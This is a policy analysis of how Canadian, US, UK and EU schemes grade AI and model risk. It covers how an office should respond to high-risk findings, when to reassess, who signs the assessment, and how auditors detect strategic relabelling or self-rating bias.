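Canadian federal departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for systems that make or support decisions about people. When they don't know an answer, they are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. That may be workable early in a project, since departments must repeat the assessment before launch, but it rewards teams for not finding out the answer.

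The Canadian method adds up points from 65 questions about risk, to a maximum of 169, and the percentage scored places a system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The largest share, 55 points, is for the data the system uses. Questions on impact carry 52 points, and the single question on the type of decision carries 8. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact, and nothing elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Few real systems would score nothing elsewhere, but because the points are added, modest scores for data or design can still offset a very high score for impact on people.

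Another 41 questions cover safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction would move a system with 130 risk points, or 77%, from Level IV to Level III. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before amendments in June 2025, Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, while the department's deputy head could approve Level III systems. At both levels a person had to make the final decision. Levels I and II could run without direct human involvement, though Level II already required a review by at least one outside expert.

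Banks were grading their models before most organisations used AI. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model's materiality by its exposure, meaning how much business depends on the output, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Material models warrant more rigorous testing and oversight.

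The guidance has large gaps for anyone who wants to borrow it. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can act on unsafe practices. It leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new, and the OCC, one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask banks about them. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The income averaging in Robodebt was simple arithmetic, so a benefits office that copied this exclusion would leave off its list the kind of system that did the most harm in the previous cases.

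The British approach is broader. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Each model is graded by materiality and complexity, and its tier determines how often and how deeply the bank validates it. Banks should also consider applying the rules to complex algorithms that are not models but materially affect decisions. Their inventories should compare each model's intended use with its actual use. In the invented office, that comparison exposed the fraud score on the caseworkers' screens.

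Language models strain this system too. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms warned that validating models by understanding their inner workings would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. Some suggested testing and monitoring outcomes instead, as the invented office does with its known-answer files.

Many British financial firms must also identify their important business services, those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. They set a maximum tolerable disruption for each service, map the people, technology and suppliers it depends on, and test whether they can stay within the limit. The invented office did something similar when it calculated how long it could work without the recommender. This method is better suited to tools that stop than to tools that keep running and give wrong answers,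 so it can supplement a ranking by harm but not replace it.

The EU's AI Act places the same basic duties on any organisation that uses a high-risk system, and these will start to apply to benefits systems in December 2027. The organisation must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them, and a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties would probably cover both the recommender and the fraud scorer, but they don't help the office choose which needs attention first.

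| Scheme | What receives the grade | What a high grade triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian federal directive (before June 2025) | A decision system, in four levels | Outside review, notice, a human final decision, training, senior approval |
| US federal agencies | An AI use, either high-impact or not | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training and appeals, or the agency must stop the use |
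| US bank guidance | A model, by exposure and purpose | More rigorous testing and oversight, without enforceable standards |
| UK bank principles | A model, by materiality and complexity | Deeper and more frequent validation |
| UK important business services | A service, by the harm of disruption | A limit on disruption, a map of dependencies, tests |
| EU AI Act | A system, by intended purpose | Oversight, monitoring, logs, notice, suspension if risky |

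Most of these schemes grade the technology. If the invented office halved its staff, the recommender would keep its grade under nearly all of them, although caseworkers would have far less time to catch its mistakes.

### Choosing a response

A high rank shows that a workflow needs work, and the four findings behind the rank show what kind. An office that responds to every high rank by adding human review will often choose the wrong fix.

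| Finding | Response | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes decisions nobody meant it to feed, or makes them worse | Remove the AI from that step | Take the fraud score off the caseworkers' screens |
| People abandon right answers for wrong advice | Require their judgement first | Little to gain yet |
| Error rates are unknown, or errors may arrive together | Sample more, by type of case | Check 100 decisions a month, split by claim type |
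| Flags wait unexamined | Add reviewers, or flag fewer cases | 600 flags a year that nobody examines |
| Warnings reach people who cannot act | Change who can stop the tool | Let a named manager and her deputy suspend the recommender |
| Prevention would cost more than the remaining harm | Accept the risk in writing | Meeting notes in case files |

Removing the AI from one step is often less disruptive than it sounds, because the office can keep using the tool everywhere else. If the office took the fraud scores off caseworkers' screens, investigators would still get them.

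Requiring caseworkers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's proposal would suit a workflow where most of those who follow wrong proposals were right at the start. In the audit, most of them had already made the same mistake themselves, so the 60% over-reliance rate doesn't by itself show that the measure would suit this workflow.

Adding reviewers can harm honest people as well as catch fraud. Examining the 600 backlogged fraud flags would take 3,600 hours and find about 250 frauds, worth £325,000 to the office, or about £90 per hour of review. It would also put 350 more honest people through an investigation. If 28% of them missed the deadline and appeals corrected a fifth of the resulting refusals, about 78 would lose £2,000 each. Subtracting those losses leaves a net benefit of about £47 an hour, so the office should fix the letter before it hires more reviewers.

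Giving someone the power to stop the tool may take only a meeting and a change to the supplier's contract, and the drill described earlier will show whether it worked. For the invented office, this is probably the best value of the responses in the table, because a fault that lasts two weeks instead of eight causes about a quarter as many errors.

A written acceptance of risk should state the estimated harm, who would suffer it, why the office is not preventing it, who accepted it and when the acceptance expires. The OMB memorandum gives American agencies a formal way to accept a risk. An agency can waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would "create an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but it must report the waiver publicly. Few agencies have used waivers. One that has is the Department of Energy, whose chief AI officer waived the independent review for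 a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

### Events that call for a new map

The map describes a workflow as it was when someone examined it, so later changes to the workflow can make the map outdated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a useful list of changes that require a new assessment of a system, including upgrading what it can do, changing which clients it affects, and using it for a related or different service. Routine maintenance, security patches, a new hosting location and minor retraining do not require one.

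With language models, it is hard to tell which changes are minor. A supplier may describe a new model version as a routine improvement, but it can change the tool's mistakes and handovers, just as switching to the fallback model would. The invented office should therefore rerun its known-answer files and the chatbot's 100 test questions after every version change. If the scores barely change, it can keep its existing map. The office also saves the software version with each decision, so it can spot a change that the supplier did not mention.

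The Canadian list covers changes to the system and its use, but reliance can also shift when the software stays the same. If applications rise by 10% and staff hours fall by 10%, the invented office's caseworkers have under 10 minutes a file instead of 12, and the audit no longer describes how they work. An organisation should redo part of its map after staff cuts, a rise in volume, a new eligibility rule or the departure of the colleague whom everyone asks for advice. It needs to update only the affected findings, such as the measures of reliance and escalation after a staff cut, or the error rate after a new benefit rule.

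The office can turn some of these events into automatic alerts. It might reopen the entry if the median time per file falls by 15%, if the override rate changes by half, or if monthly volume rises by a fifth. These starting thresholds are arbitrary, and experience will show which ones trigger too many alerts. Financial firms seem to find this difficult. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, and that some of the weaker firms had not adapted their monitoring as their AI systems changed.

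Workflows can also change gradually, without any single event, as when the radiotherapy specialists increasingly approved plans quickly. For workflows near the top of the ranking, the office should repeat the full reliance audit once a year and check 200 files from the override log every quarter. The audit takes 400 hours and each quarterly check takes 70, for a total of 680 hours, or about 3% of the caseworkers' year. Lower-ranked workflows could have the 200-file check just once a year, and for harmless ones the office could simply ask each year whether their use has changed.

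Small audits detect drift poorly. If each annual audit includes 40 wrong proposals, the results from two years would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A rise from 60% to 70% would be serious but would probably go unnoticed. Pooling the quarterly samples helps, as does tracking review times, which are available for every file.

### Who signs and who checks

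The process owner drafts the entry and risk staff recalculate the rating from the evidence, but someone with the power to stop the workflow should sign the entry. In the invented office, the director signs for the top-ranked workflows and the heads of department sign for the rest. The signature should go beside the two harm figures, one for the office's losses and one for applicants' losses, so that the signer can't later claim to have approved the form without seeing them.

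British banks follow a similar division. A model's owner is responsible for assigning it to the correct tier, and the Bank of England expects somebody independent to reassess the tier at each validation. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole system. Each bank assesses itself against the principles every year and reports the results to its board, and internal auditors check whether the arrangements work. Under the American guidance, anyone who challenges a model needs expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to force a change, so a junior risk analyst who can only comment on a director's entry would not qualify.

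### Labels that change before a deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy had done the same for both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

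Some of these changes may be right. Copilot is a general office assistant, so labelling the whole product high-impact may have been overcautious. The policy is also meant to get tools retired if they cannot meet its requirements. The inventories alone are not enough to judge the changes, because they list the new label but not what changed in the work.

An auditor needs dated copies of the map so that she can list every workflow whose rank fell in the three months before a deadline. For each one, she asks what changed in the workflow itself, not just in the wording of its entry. Suppose that in the invented office eight labels fell before a deadline and none rose. If honest corrections were as likely to go up as down, all eight would fall about once in 256 times. Cautious first ratings would also lead to honest downgrades, so the pattern is a reason to repeat the tests on those eight workflows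 but not enough to accuse anyone. If the office says it has retired a tool, she checks the usage logs for the following month.

She should also compare public statements with the entries. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as unfinished.

The office can make late relabelling less attractive by keeping the old duties in force until somebody independent has confirmed the lower rank.

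### Owners who rate their own work

A process owner may rate her workflow too low because she believes her staff check everything, or because a high rank would bring her extra work. The auditor can test for this by rating a random sample of workflows from the raw evidence, without seeing the owners' ratings. Suppose the auditor rates 20 workflows, agrees with the owners on 10, rates 9 as more serious and rates 1 as less serious. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the auditor would give the more serious rating in at least 9 of the 10 disagreements about 1% of the time.

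Scores near a tier boundary are also worth checking. If a dozen workflows score between 45% and 50% and only one between 51% and 55%, owners have probably been adjusting their answers to stay in the lower tier. Many "unknown" answers in low-ranked entries suggest the same, particularly under a rule like Canada's that gives unknowns the fewest points.

### Maps that become paperwork

Checklists encourage people to believe that a complete form means a safe system. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, acknowledge this criticism of their own checklist, and in their training sessions groups debate which concerns matter most instead of ticking off every question. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how institutions carry out the assessments.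 The Financial Conduct Authority wants human oversight to be more than box-ticking, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Some of the firms it looked at had deployed AI before settling who was responsible, and had no clear route for raising problems when they emerged.

It is easy to tell when a map is no longer being kept current. Ten entries share the same paragraph about human oversight. Some fields have been marked "not known" for a year, and the person assigned to fill them in has left. No rank has changed since the first version, although the office has replaced a supplier and lost a tenth of its staff. Caseworkers have never seen the entry for their own workflow, and they don't recognise their work in it when the auditor reads it to them.

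She can also ask the director for the last three decisions that the map changed, such as withdrawing a tool from a step, adding a contract clause or moving reviewers from one queue to another. If there are none, she should spend a morning sitting with the people who do the highest-ranked workflow and compare what she sees with its entry in the map.
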